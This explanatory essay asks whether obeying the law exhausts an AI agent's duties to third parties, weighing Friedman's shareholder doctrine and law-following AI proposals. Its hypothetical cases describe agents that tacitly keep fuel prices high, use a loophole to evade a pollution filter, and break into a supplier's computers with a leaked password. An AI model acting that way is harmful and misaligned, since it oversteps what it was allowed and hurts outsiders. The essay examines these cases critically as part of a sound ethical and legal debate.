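# Is obeying the law all that an AI agent owes to third parties?

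## The claim and four cases to test it on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, pricing, filing or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows and whose interests it serves. Its actions also affect third parties, meaning anyone other than its principals, such as a competitor who loses a sale, a family downwind of a factory, or a company whose server the agent logs into. The compliance view holds that an agent that obeys the law has met all its duties to third parties.

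The economist Milton Friedman defended a similar view earlier in business ethics, arguing that a firm may seek profit freely within the "rules of the game". For AI agents, this is also a design question, because developers have to decide in advance which of a principal's orders an agent will refuse.

### Two claims in one

The compliance view combines two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. The obedience claim is that an AI agent must obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the principal. The sufficiency claim is that the agent owes third parties nothing further. If a lawful action would serve the principal, the agent does not owe it to third parties to hold back, however badly the action would hurt them.

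A principal who accepts the sufficiency claim can still instruct an agent to be generous. The claim makes a difference when the principal has given no such instruction, because the agent then has a duty to its principal and owes third parties nothing beyond obeying the law. On this view, an agent that passed up a lawful gain to spare a stranger would be giving away something that belonged to its principal.

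The obedience claim has wide support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building AI systems around legal rules and methods, reports that users, developers and policymakers generally expect AI systems to comply with the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. Some exceptions narrow the claim without undermining it. Kolt and colleagues think it clear that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they also mention a driver who speeds in a medical emergency.

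The sufficiency claim is the disputed one, and even the scholars who argue most strongly for obedience reject it. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient", because law encodes only a small part of what a community values. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that the law is "certainly not a complete guide to moral behavior". A footnote in the 2025 article adds that many immoral actions are legal, "often rightfully so". Legislators have good reasons to leave some wrongs legal. Policing every broken promise between friends would be too expensive and intrusive, yet nobody infers from the absence of a statute that such promises do not matter. So the lawfulness of an act does not show that it wrongs no one, and a defender of the sufficiency claim needs a further premise to reach that conclusion.

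### Three views that claim less for the law

It is easy to slide from the compliance view into one of three neighbouring positions, each of which is easier to defend.

One view, held by Kolt and colleagues, treats law as a floor beneath other duties; they call legal compliance a "lower bound". An agent must obey the law and may also owe outsiders, for example, honesty where a misleading answer would be legal. The floor view and the compliance view agree on every unlawful act and differ only on lawful harm, so evidence of how much damage agents do when they break the law supports both equally.

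Another view treats law as the default where nobody knows of anything better. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this when they compare alignment to law with "value-alignment", in which an agent works under ethical constraints that its developer has usually chosen. They prefer law because elected legislatures make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, its prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts settle disputes about what it means. They cite Google's trouble in early 2024, when an attempt to diversify the output of its Gemini image generator led it to draw German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. These are good reasons to be wary of letting a company write an agent's ethics, but they concern who may choose the constraints and how confidently. An agent may still owe people something that its developer has no authority to define. If a legitimate public body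 settled on some further duty, a holder of the default view would adopt it, while a holder of the compliance view would have no reason to unless the body made it law.

The last position also drops the obedience claim, and treats legal penalties only as something to weigh against the gain from breaking the law. The idea goes back to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described a person interested in the law only for the material consequences of breaking it. Such a person breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the sanction. If the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is $1,000, so this person would break the rule for a gain of $1,500. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way on its principal's behalf an "AI henchman".

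Some have recommended the same reasoning to managers. Mokhiber writes in *Rotten to the Core*, a hostile account, that the law professors Easterbrook and Fischel claimed in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982) that managers not only may but should break rules when it pays. He gives the example of a delivery truck that double-parks. The compliance view is stricter. It needs something like what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person treats a legal rule as a guide to conduct and not just as a forecast of penalties.

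### What a human agent owes outsiders

The words "principal", "agent" and "third party" come from agency law, the law about people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. The resulting duties include acting loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship and complying with all the principal's lawful instructions.

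The word "lawful" matters to outsiders because an agent has no duty to carry out an illegal order, and one who does so cannot escape personal liability by showing that the principal gave the order. Agents are also personally liable for their own carelessness. In an example from Business Law Today, someone who negligently causes a car accident while driving for a company is liable to the injured person whether or not the company is liable as well. Lumen Learning's *Agent's Personal Liability for Torts and Contracts; Termination of Agency* explains that it would be bad policy to excuse people for their own fault because they were working for somebody else. The employer is usually liable too, if the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

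Under contract law, by contrast, an agent who orders $25 million of rolled aluminium for an aircraft manufacturer does not have to pay if the manufacturer defaults, because neither side expected that. In return, the agent owes the seller some candour. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a seller who does not know that a principal exists may treat the agent as the buyer and sue for the price. An agent also implicitly guarantees having the authority to make the deal, and a third party who loses money because that was false can sue. Riedl and Desai see these rules as a protection against negative externalities, which are costs that a transaction puts on people who are not party to it. If principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and disown the losses, nobody would deal with agents.

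The agent owes loyalty only to its principal. Outside contract, it owes third parties roughly what any member of the public owes them, which is fairly little. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, ordinarily requires people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but it imposes no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing economic loss.

I doubt that the compliance view gains much support from its apparent resemblance to ordinary agency law, with software in the human's place. Agency law is a list of legal liabilities, and such a list can't prove that an agent owes nothing else. It also developed around human agents, who are subject to other restraints. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues mention fear of prison, damage to reputation and "innate personal morality." Under the Restatement, an agent can also renounce the principal's authority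 at any time, whatever the contract between them, so a purchasing manager who finds a lawful order repugnant can resign.

An AI agent lacks these restraints unless somebody builds in a substitute. It is also not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai point out that software does not agree to serve a principal, and that the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents do not apply to it.

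### Four cases

Case A is ordinary competition. A wholesaler of restaurant supplies tells its agent to win new business. The agent works out which restaurants buy from a rival, offers them lower prices and faster delivery, and signs up a third of them in a month. It tells no lies and uses no confidential information. The rival closes a depot and lays people off. The rival's loss is deliberate, or at least entirely foreseeable, and the law permits it because customers benefit when suppliers compete for them. On the compliance view the agent owes the rival nothing, and almost everyone would agree in this case. A duty to avoid harming third parties would forbid the better offer, and so would a duty to avoid externalities, taken literally, since the rival was not a party to the new contracts. Any duty added to the legal minimum must therefore still allow case A. The compliance view is unclear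 only at the margin, for instance if the agent sold below cost to bankrupt the rival and raise prices later.

In case B, a chain of petrol stations gives a pricing agent an equally innocent instruction, to maximise profit over the year. The agent tries price cuts and finds that nearby stations, which use agents of their own, match every cut within hours, so cutting never raises profit. It stops cutting. The other agents have learned the same thing, and prices in the town settle well above their earlier level. No agent has sent a message to another, and no manager has spoken to a competitor. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices but leaves each free to choose a high price alone. If the law goes no further, the compliance view implies that the agent owes drivers nothing and may carry on. Kolt and colleagues think that law-abiding agents could reduce collusion, but only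 if the legal system targets the conduct in question, and in case B it may not. Imagining a human in the agent's place does not help, because a human who did the same might also be within the law. It is unclear whether a pattern of matched prices could itself count as an agreement, and what an agent should do while courts have not decided.

In case C, a regulation requires any plant that emits more than 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year to install a filter. A manufacturer's plant emits 120, and the manufacturer asks its agent to cut compliance costs. The agent files accurate papers that split the site into two companies, each with a plant emitting 60 tonnes. Under the rule's wording, neither plant needs a filter, but the people living nearby are exposed to as much pollution as before. The agent has used a loophole, following the letter of the rule (what it literally says) while defeating its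 spirit (the purpose for which regulators made it). The compliance view can't be applied here until someone decides whether "the law" means the letter or the spirit. A textualist, who reads a statute by its plain meaning, may find nothing wrong, while a purposivist, who reads it in light of its aim, may find that the plant needed a filter all along. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to respect the spirit as well as the letter, though they concede that lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients.

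How the law is drafted also matters. A threshold of 100 tonnes is a rule, which fixes in advance what is forbidden, as a speed limit does. Regulators could instead have written a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care to limit emissions, and left a court to judge afterwards whether a manufacturer had met it. The split would then have been much harder to defend, but honest manufacturers would have been less sure what the law required of them.

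Case D involves an act that the law forbids to people. A firm asks its agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries keep arriving late. The agent finds a password that one of the supplier's engineers left in a public code file, uses it to enter the supplier's computers, and copies the shipping schedule into its report. The firm never imagined a break-in, and the agent's developer did not intend one. An employee who knowingly did this would probably have committed a crime, so under the obedience claim the agent seems to have done wrong. Read literally, though, the claim may not have that result, because the law does not currently impose duties on software, and many crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, which no human in the story had. Possibly nobody has committed a crime, and the supplier would then have no complaint against the agent under the claim.

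Few people would accept that result. The usual remedy is the as-if-human standard, which judges an agent's act by the law that would apply if a person had done it. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing systems along these lines, and they find some support in recent California and New York statutes, which describe certain risks from advanced AI models as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The standard does much to fix case D, but someone must still decide what the imagined human was thinking. An employee who honestly believed the published password was an invitation might have a defence that a colleague who knew better would not.

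## The business-ethics view that firms owe outsiders only obedience to the rules

A lawful act can still wrong somebody, so anyone who claims that obeying the law is enough has to explain why an agent may ignore that wrong. Business ethics offers an explanation, developed for firms. Lawyers and economists have long argued about whether a company's managers should serve only its shareholders or also its stakeholders, meaning employees, customers, neighbours and anyone else the company affects. Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the debate at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the Harvard Law Review.

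Milton Friedman made the most famous case for the shareholders' side in September 1970. Executives had begun giving speeches about the social responsibilities of business, and activist shareholders were pressing General Motors to act on them. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) replied that only people can have responsibilities, and that an executive's primary responsibility is to the owners who employ him.

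Friedman stated the limits on profit-seeking twice. Early in the essay, he wrote that owners generally want to make as much money as possible within "the basic rules of the society", both those in law and those "embodied in ethical custom". At the end, he quoted his book *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which requires a business to stay within the rules of the game, meaning that it "engages in open and free competition without deception or fraud". Neither limit is simply obedience to the law. For example, a private seller who truthfully says that a car has had one owner, knowing that the owner was a driving school, has deceived the buyer but may have broken no law.

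### The argument in four premises

Friedman objected to executives who hold down prices to help fight inflation, cut pollution by more than the law or the company's own interest requires, or hire the long-term unemployed over better-qualified applicants to reduce poverty. His argument has four premises, including an assumption it needs.

1. Managers spend other people's resources. If the executive's good works lower profits, the shareholders pay for them. Customers pay if prices rise, and employees pay if wages fall.
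2. Managers have no public mandate to set social policy. An executive who takes money from these groups for a social purpose is in effect raising a tax and deciding how to spend it. Democracies divide those powers among elected and judicial bodies that check one another, whereas shareholders choose executives to serve shareholders.
3. Managers lack the knowledge to set social policy well. Running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation. Holding down one product's price might only divert spending to other goods or create a shortage, and nobody can tell the executive how large the company's fair share of the burden is.
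4. Law, made and enforced by others, keeps harm to outsiders within acceptable bounds.

The 1970 essay offers little explicit defence of premise 4, but the conclusion depends on it. The other three premises show at most that managers are the wrong people to look after outsiders, which would be a poor reason for nobody to do it. Friedman had said more about the premise in 1962. *Moral Agency, Profits and the Firm*, which restates his position in economic terms, points out that he wanted government to act as an umpire who makes, interprets and enforces the rules. He also wanted it to deal with "neighborhood effects", his name for externalities such as pollution.

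Later scholars put premise 4 at the centre. In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, Elhauge (2005) describes and then attacks what he calls the canonical view in law and economics. On that view, a general law should forbid or tax conduct that harms others too much, whether or not a corporation is responsible. If the conduct does no impermissible harm, a corporation serves society best by maximising its profits.

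Friedman's argument leaves executives free to be generous in private life. He allowed that an executive may have duties to family, conscience, church or country, and may give away part of his salary or refuse to work for certain companies. In these choices the executive acts as a principal, using his own money and time.

### Other people's resources

Elhauge points out that a manager who gives up profit takes something from shareholders only if they had a right to the maximum profit. Calling the sacrifice a "tax" assumes they had that right, which is the question in dispute. If corporate law lets managers decline to clear-cut a forest, someone who buys shares in a timber company should expect that they might decline. Friedman's defenders could answer that companies ought then to promise their investors maximum profit, but few investors seem to have insisted on such a promise. Elhauge reports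 that corporations have not written an enforceable duty to maximise profits into their charters, and that 90 percent of them have instead removed managers' liability even for breaches of the weakly enforced duty of care.

Shareholders may also want restraint. Friedman answered that they can spend their own money on good causes. That is persuasive for charitable gifts, since a company can pay a dividend and let each shareholder choose a charity. It is much less persuasive when the company's operations cause the harm. Suppose a refinery can prevent a spill for $1 million, and cleaning up afterwards would cost $10 million. If the refinery pays out the $1 million as a dividend instead, shareholders can't use it to undo the damage. They also can't each choose how safely the refinery runs, as they can each choose a charity.

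These replies still make a company's treatment of outsiders depend on what its owners want. A company that holds back because its shareholders want it to is following their instructions, and the outsiders it affects have no claim of their own.

A more basic difficulty is that premise 1 concerns what a manager owes an owner, while the question is what either of them owes outsiders. Friedman said that a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a social purpose spends his own money and has every right to, but this doesn't settle whether he ever has a duty to. If a proprietor would wrong the neighbours by running a lawful process that makes them ill, hiring a manager to run it does not remove the wrong. And if the neighbours do have a claim, a manager who shuts the process down is no more giving away the proprietor's money than one who pays the firm's debts. Anyone who rejects this argument has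 to say that the neighbours have no claim because the process is lawful, which simply restates the sufficiency claim. Premise 1 therefore gives the sufficiency claim no independent support, although it does explain why a manager should not be charitable with company funds.

### Mandate and knowledge

Friedman's point about mandates is strong against the ambitions he was attacking. Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, collects statements from the period that now look startling. In 1960 one writer wanted businessmen to supervise the whole economy and make sure it met the public's expectations. The public had not elected businessmen to do that and could not vote them out.

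But a company can hold back from harm without governing. Hess separates moral duties, which any moral agent has, from political duties, which belong to governments because they may use force over a whole community and must answer to it. A company that declines to poison a river is not setting national environmental policy. Of Friedman's three examples, inflation and poverty are broad conditions that no single company caused, but with pollution the company is the source of the harm. Here his word "tax" can be turned against him. If a plant saves $1 million a year by releasing fumes that cost its neighbours $3 million, its manager has also imposed a cost on people who had no vote in the matter.

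Friedman anticipated the objection that problems such as pollution are too urgent to wait for legislation. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. His answer fits a campaign that has lost a vote, but not a harm that legislators have never considered, perhaps because the practice is new or only the company knows about it. The legal scholar Christopher Stone emphasized this weakness of law in the 1970s. A legislature may leave a practice alone because the majority has considered and accepted it or because no one has examined it, and premise 2 works only in the first case.

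The argument from ignorance is similarly limited. An executive can't predict what one price will do to national inflation, and Friedman was right that an executive who tried to curb inflation this way might make things worse. But firms often know more than regulators about harm close to home. A plant manager, for example, may know what is in the waste water years before a regulator does. Elhauge makes a related point about conscience in general, noting that people already know what they did, while courts have to reconstruct it from evidence at great expense.

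Managers can see the effects of a decision up close and still not know whether it is right. A timber company that stops clear-cutting may protect a forest and put a town out of work, and people disagree about whether that is worthwhile. A manager facing such a choice has some reason to defer to the law, at least if legislators have considered both the forest and the jobs. But a manager who finds that a lawful solvent is making the neighbours ill faces no comparable uncertainty.

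### Whether law keeps harm within bounds

Premise 4 could fail because legislators are slow, careless or corrupt. Elhauge argues that it would fail even without these faults, because the best possible laws would still leave a good deal of harmful conduct legal.

The argument starts from the fact that courts and legislators have imperfect information, so any prohibition they write will miss some harmful acts and catch some harmless ones. Widening it to catch more harmful acts also catches more harmless ones, and past some point does more harm than good. A sensible legislature stops there, knowing that some harmful conduct remains legal. Better information would help, but only up to a point. Constant video surveillance of everybody might expose more wrongdoing, but most people would think the loss of privacy too great, even if the cameras were free and everyone agreed on how to interpret the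 tapes.

Markets do not reliably prevent harms that the law permits. Elhauge imagines furniture that sells for $1 less because the maker uses clear-cut timber, though each piece causes environmental damage that consumers value at $10. One buyer's choice will not determine whether the clear-cutting continues, so each buyer has reason to take the discount whether or not others boycott the furniture, and the $10 harm occurs.

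Most societies also rely on what Elhauge calls social and moral sanctions: shame, guilt, the disapproval of friends, and the sense that some things are not done. He credits them with much everyday compliance with the law. For example, Americans widely pay their taxes even though the government is extremely unlikely to detect and prosecute evasion, and city dwellers clean up after their dogs where nobody enforces the rule.

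Elhauge's next inference bears directly on premise 4. Legislators can count on conscience to stop much bad behaviour, so they can keep prohibitions narrow and penalties modest, which spares people the burdens of heavy-handed law. The law is lenient partly because it was written for people with other restraints. An actor who obeys the law but lacks those restraints will do more harm than the legislators allowed for, and the usual evidence that the law works tolerably well comes from people who have them. A duty to maximise profit would make managers act as though they lacked them.

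Social pressure can push people to act wrongly. Elhauge concedes that in a racist society it may lead people into racist conduct, but replies that such a society's laws are likely to be bad too. He assumes only that a society's norms do more good than harm by that society's own standards. A reader who doubts this would have reason to prefer the law alone, although Elhauge knows of no society that has distrusted its norms enough to impose a duty of profit-maximisation on everyone.

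### When firms help to write the rules

Premise 4 also says that others make the law, but large firms lobby legislators, fund campaigns and comment on draft regulations, and much of this is legal. In *The Win-Win That Wasn’t*, Kovvali and Strine (2023) raise this objection to Easterbrook and Fischel, whose work suggests that society does best when corporate leaders attend only to the share price and leave other interests to other institutions. Kovvali and Strine argue that, in practice, investors can profit by shifting political power to themselves.

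Suppose a safety rule costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm to people living nearby. For $2 million, the company can run a lawful campaign that has an even chance of getting the rule repealed. The expected saving in the first year alone is $5 million, so a manager who must seek every lawful profit has to run the campaign. The neighbours' expected loss is $15 million. If there are a million of them, that is $15 each, so hardly any of them will hire a lobbyist. If the campaign succeeds, the company can cause the harm and truthfully say that it obeys the law.

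Friedman had little room to object to companies lobbying for bad laws. He disliked it when businessmen asked for government controls on wages and prices, but he criticised their judgement about their own interests, calling the requests short-sighted and even suicidal. In the same essay, he said that companies damage a free society when they pass off profitable spending as social conscience, but that it would be inconsistent of him to ask executives to stop, since that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. The same reasoning would prevent him from asking them not to lobby for such laws.

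One answer is that lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics. Hess lists petitioning the government among the ordinary activities of a business and finds nothing inherently wrong with it, while accepting that companies can abuse it. Legislators need to hear what a rule will cost, and rival firms or campaign groups may argue the other side. This justifies honest lobbying where there is some real opposition, but it does not help much with the case of the neighbours at $15 each.

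Another answer is to let the law regulate lobbying too, but firms can lobby over those rules as well. Finally, a defender might accept a duty not to corrupt the process by which a society makes its rules. Where firms have real political influence, premise 4 seems believable only if they have some duty of this kind. But much of what such a duty forbids would be legal, so the defender would have given up the claim that obeying the law is enough.

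The objection does not support trusting executives to do good at their own discretion. A company with enough influence to rewrite a safety rule is also a worrying choice to set social goals, and Hess's fear of companies that start to govern applies fully to it.

### Poker, profitable violations and the discretion of managers

Friedman's position has neighbours that allow firms more than he did, and at least one that uses corporate law against him.

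Albert Carr compared business to poker in a 1968 Harvard Business Review article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* In a passage that Hess quotes, Carr wrote that business "has the impersonal character of a game", with its own strategy and ethics. Poker players have no grounds to resent a bluff, since they all knew about bluffing when they sat down. On this view, a businessperson who misleads a counterpart within the accepted rules has done nothing wrong.

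A set of teaching notes, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, lists the factual claims on which Carr relied: ordinary business practice violates everyday morality, most businesspeople accept this, and a company that refuses to join in puts itself at a serious disadvantage. The notes distinguish sharply between surviving and succeeding. Which one Carr meant matters, because a company that must bluff or close has a better excuse than one that must bluff to grow faster. Even if all these claims are true, what businesspeople tolerate in one another does not settle what they are morally allowed to do.

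Carr's comparison of business to poker is weakest for third parties. Poker players choose to play and can stop, but a family living downwind of a factory made no such choice and can lose its health. Even customers and employees, who choose to deal with the company, may risk their savings or years of their working lives without having agreed that it may deceive them. Friedman ruled out deception as well as fraud, so Carr comes closer than he does to claiming that a firm may do whatever the law allows.

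Easterbrook and Fischel go further than Carr and advise firms to break some rules when doing so is profitable. Their advice, in a footnote that Elhauge reproduces, rests on a theory of optimal sanctions that treats a fine as a price. Suppose double-parking costs other drivers $40, the fine is $40, and wardens catch every offender. On this theory, a delivery firm that saves $100 by double-parking should do it, because the saving exceeds the harm and the fine covers the harm. They exclude from this advice acts that are *malum in se*, or wrong in themselves, such as violence.

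The theory requires penalties to be set correctly. If wardens catch only one offender in four, the fine must be $160 for the expected penalty to equal the $40 harm. If the fine stays at $40, the expected penalty is $10, and a firm would double-park to save $15 even though this costs other people $40. So the argument needs a stronger version of premise 4, in which the law both forbids the right things and sets the right penalty for every violation. Few people believe that about any actual legal system.

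According to Elhauge, most people who favour a duty to maximise profit reject this and accept that managers must obey the law even at a loss. He thinks this concession seriously weakens their position. If legal penalties were sufficient, there would be no reason to insist on obedience where the penalty is too small to deter. Insisting on it amounts to admitting that society also needs managers to respond to something other than penalties, and then it is hard to see why they should respond to it only by obeying the law. Someone could resist this inference by saying that managers must obey statutes because a legislature with a democratic mandate passed them, whereas moral opinions have no such backing. That reply relies on premise 2, with the limits already described.

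Elhauge also argues that corporate law does not oblige managers to take every lawful profit, though people often suppose it does. He reports that, as of 2005, no American state had a statute imposing such a duty, every state authorised unprofitable corporate donations, and thirty states had passed statutes that let or required managers to consider groups other than shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts also defer to managers' decisions unless there is something like a conflict of interest. A manager who declines to clear-cut a forest can nearly always say that the decision may help the company's reputation in the long run, and a court will rarely try to prove otherwise.

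Donohue, in *Comment on Elhauge*, describes the dominant view a little differently, as holding that managers do have a duty to maximise profits within the law, but that no one can enforce it in practice because a well-advised manager can protect almost any decision by using the right words. The difference matters to a conscientious manager, because sparing the forest would breach a duty on Donohue's description, though without penalty, but would breach none on Elhauge's.

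Elhauge says managers have a discretion, not a duty, to sacrifice profit, so outsiders gain no right. He thinks this discretion should have limits, and suggests that managers exceed it if they clearly reduce profits by more than 10 percent, a figure he takes from the religious tithe. His argument means that a manager can't excuse a harmful but lawful act by saying that corporate law compelled it, but it doesn't show that the act wronged anyone.

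Another worry is that managers will use the discretion for themselves. Easterbrook and Fischel developed their position while studying companies that faced a takeover bid and sued the bidder under antitrust law, the American law against monopoly. They argued that managers who brought these suits, which look public-spirited, must be protecting their own positions, because the target company would benefit from any violation. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and a co-author examined corporate leaders' incentives and past use of discretion. They concluded that relying on those leaders to protect stakeholders is inadequate and substantially counterproductive.

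Elhauge replies that managers already have some freedom to depart from what shareholders want. Competition, takeovers and shareholder votes limit that freedom, so a manager who uses it to benefit the public has less left to use for personal comforts. This answers the fear that managers will be too generous, but it is a weaker answer to Bebchuk, who complains that they do too little for stakeholders. If Bebchuk is right, outsiders would be unwise to depend on managers' goodwill, and better laws become more urgent. But managers' tendency to neglect outsiders doesn't affect any moral claims outsiders may have.

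### What Friedman meant by "ethical custom"

Some readers think that Friedman's words about custom add almost nothing. *Moral Agency, Profits and the Firm* treats ethical custom as the rules that legislators have not yet codified, and concludes that one can probably reduce Friedman's thesis to playing the market game within legal rules. It notes that in 1962 he said a society can't rely on custom alone to interpret and enforce its rules, and so needs an umpire. It adds that competition tends to eliminate any custom that costs money to follow, and that the law already covers much of what a ban on "deception or fraud" would forbid.

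None of this quite supports the reduction. Even if a custom needs an umpire to enforce it, people may have a duty to follow it before there is one, and competitors who abandon a custom under pressure may be wrong to do so. The paper itself mentions that Friedman used the sale of US savings bonds as an example of something that may come close to deception and fraud although no one could object to it in law. Friedman's sentence also names law and custom separately, which would be odd if custom bound no one until it became law.

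Hess takes Friedman's words at face value, reading him as rejecting social responsibility, the idea that companies should take on society's general problems, while accepting that ordinary moral duties bind people in business as they do everyone else. Those duties could be heavy, since Hess points out that the main traditions in moral philosophy demand far more than not lying and occasionally giving to charity. But managers meeting their individual duties doesn't guarantee that the firm will behave well, because a company full of honest people can still mislead its customers if it is badly organised. Hess therefore suggests that managers may have a duty to coordinate so that the company acts decently, or that the company may itself be an agent with moral duties.

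Hess may overstate Friedman's objection to social responsibility. According to Hess, Friedman opposed it even when it was profitable and the shareholders consented, because it intruded on government. But Friedman did not object to a proprietor spending his own money on social purposes, and he thought self-interest justified a company's profitable gifts to its home town. This does not affect the reading of "ethical custom".

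Cosans finds an even more demanding duty. Friedman valued freedom, and wrote that in an ideal market nobody coerces anybody and everyone who takes part benefits. Cosans derives from this a principle that businesspeople should not infringe the liberty of others, so a practice can be unethical if it imposes a significant loss on someone outside the deal without consent or compensation. The principle would protect the family downwind, but taken literally it would also protect the rival wholesaler in case A, which lost customers without consent or compensation. Friedman plainly approved of that kind of loss, so the principle needs an exception for fair competition and an account of what makes competition fair. Joseph Heath's market failures approach is one attempt at such an account.

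Friedman's own examples suggest that the custom he had in mind was mainly about honest dealing, a narrower requirement than either Hess or Cosans would like. He objected to executives who cut pollution more than the law or the company's interest requires, which he would hardly have done if he thought custom demanded it. He also admired owners who refuse to present self-interest as social conscience because they think doing so approaches fraud, but he would not ask hired executives to refuse.

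It is also unclear to whom a manager owes conformity to custom. In the first formula, conforming to law and custom is part of what the owners "generally" want, so a manager might owe it only to the owners, and owners with worse morals could waive it. The 1962 formula limits what a business may do regardless of what its owners want, so it comes closer to a duty that outsiders could invoke.

Even on the thin reading, Friedman's position differs from the compliance view as applied to firms. If custom forbids a deception that the law allows, a company that practises it has broken the rules of the game, and obeying the law does not excuse it. Friedman could say this without contradicting his argument about managers. An executive who follows a custom that the whole trade recognises is not inventing social policy, and needs no special knowledge of economics to see what the custom requires. Anyone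 who wants the pure view, in which law is the only limit, therefore has to explain why custom should not also be a limit, and premises 2 and 3 do not explain this.

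## What obeying the law means for an agent the law does not bind

The law bound Friedman's executives, but it does not currently bind AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that modern legal systems direct all their commands at human beings, and regulate even companies and governments through the people who act for them. A dog that bites a child has broken no law, although its owner may have. An AI agent currently has the same legal status as the dog, so the obedience claim, taken literally, would require it to fulfil duties it does not have.

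This also weakens claims against humans. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. In case D, an agent used a stray password to enter a supplier's computers. To hold the firm liable on this basis, the supplier would first have to show that the agent had committed a tort. If software can't commit one, the supplier must instead prove that the firm itself was careless, which is hard if the firm bought a reputable product and gave it an innocent instruction. A firm might then reduce its legal exposure by replacing a clerk with an agent.

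Where the law does not bind an AI agent, developers can build the agent to behave as though it did, or legislators can change the law so that it does.

### Behaving as though the law applied

The first solution is the as-if-human standard, under which an agent follows the laws that would bind a human in its place. In Kolt and colleagues' examples, an agent makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product and respects copyright when it builds a website, whether or not those laws apply to it. Developers can adopt this standard without waiting for legislation.

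Judging an agent as if it were human still requires someone to decide which human to imagine. If an agent drafts a lease for a stranger, the rules that would apply to a person depend on whether that person is a licensed lawyer, and the agent is neither licensed nor a layman. The test can also overlook the human limits that laws take for granted. In many places a person may stand in the street and write down the number plates of passing cars, and legislators have had little reason to prohibit this, because one person with a notebook can't learn much. An agent connected to ten thousand cameras could record enough plates to reconstruct the movements of a whole city, yet it might still pass the test if each act were judged separately.

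The standard also creates a problem for the compliance view. If no law requires an agent to behave as though it were a person, a developer who adopts the standard must have some other reason, perhaps that the supplier in case D deserves as much protection from software as from a clerk. This is a good reason, but it is a moral one, about what people owe to outsiders. Anyone who relies on it must explain why it justifies protecting the supplier only against acts that would be illegal for a clerk. A defender can answer that the standard is a stopgap, based on the law that legislators would probably pass if they considered the matter. The compliance view then depends on the second repair.

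### Duties without rights

The most developed version of the second repair is law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should give AI agents duties and require people to build agents that fulfil them.

The 2025 article defines an AI agent as a system that matches an expert at every task a person could carry out on a computer. No such system existed when the article appeared, and it was written about the agents that companies hoped to build. The article concedes that the definition would not work in a statute, because a system that could do most of these tasks would cause most of the same trouble. A very loose definition would also fail, because it would cover a great deal of ordinary software. In their 2026 workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues call the definition illustrative only.

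Under agency law, human agents may refuse illegal orders and must answer for their own wrongs. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that lawyers developed these rules on the assumption that every agent has an independent duty to follow the law. A principal who wants a crime committed must therefore find someone willing to risk committing it. Software with no duties of its own removes that obstacle, because it obeys the principal but lacks a human agent's reasons to refuse.

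O'Keefe and colleagues would restore the missing duty by making AI agents "legal actors". An entity is a legal actor if the law treats some acts as the entity's own and imposes duties on it, even if it has no rights. Legal systems already give rights to infants and people in comas while imposing few or no duties on them. Duties without rights are much rarer. The only historical example O'Keefe and colleagues give is slavery, which they mention for completeness and reject as a model.

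Their main argument is based on AI systems' existing ability to read a statute and reason about what it forbids, which no ordinary tool has. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

The proposal places one duty on the people who develop and use agents, much like a manufacturer's duty to sell retracting knives, and a separate duty on the agent. The example may seem to support only the first. But the agent's duty specifies what those people have to ensure, and breaching it is a wrong for which a firm can be held liable as an employer. In case D, the supplier could say that the agent had committed a wrong and that the firm must answer for it.

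Company law offers a precedent for building obedience into an artificial entity. American states charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve corporations that repeatedly break the law. Directors who intentionally cause a company to break the law violate their duty of good faith.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and do not want agents to follow literally every law. They think it matters far more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They are most confident that the law should require obedience from agents that do government work, because legal immunities often shield officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. They are unsure when it should require this of other agents. The wholesaler, the petrol stations and the factory in cases A to C therefore mostly fall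 outside the area where O'Keefe and colleagues think the argument is strongest.

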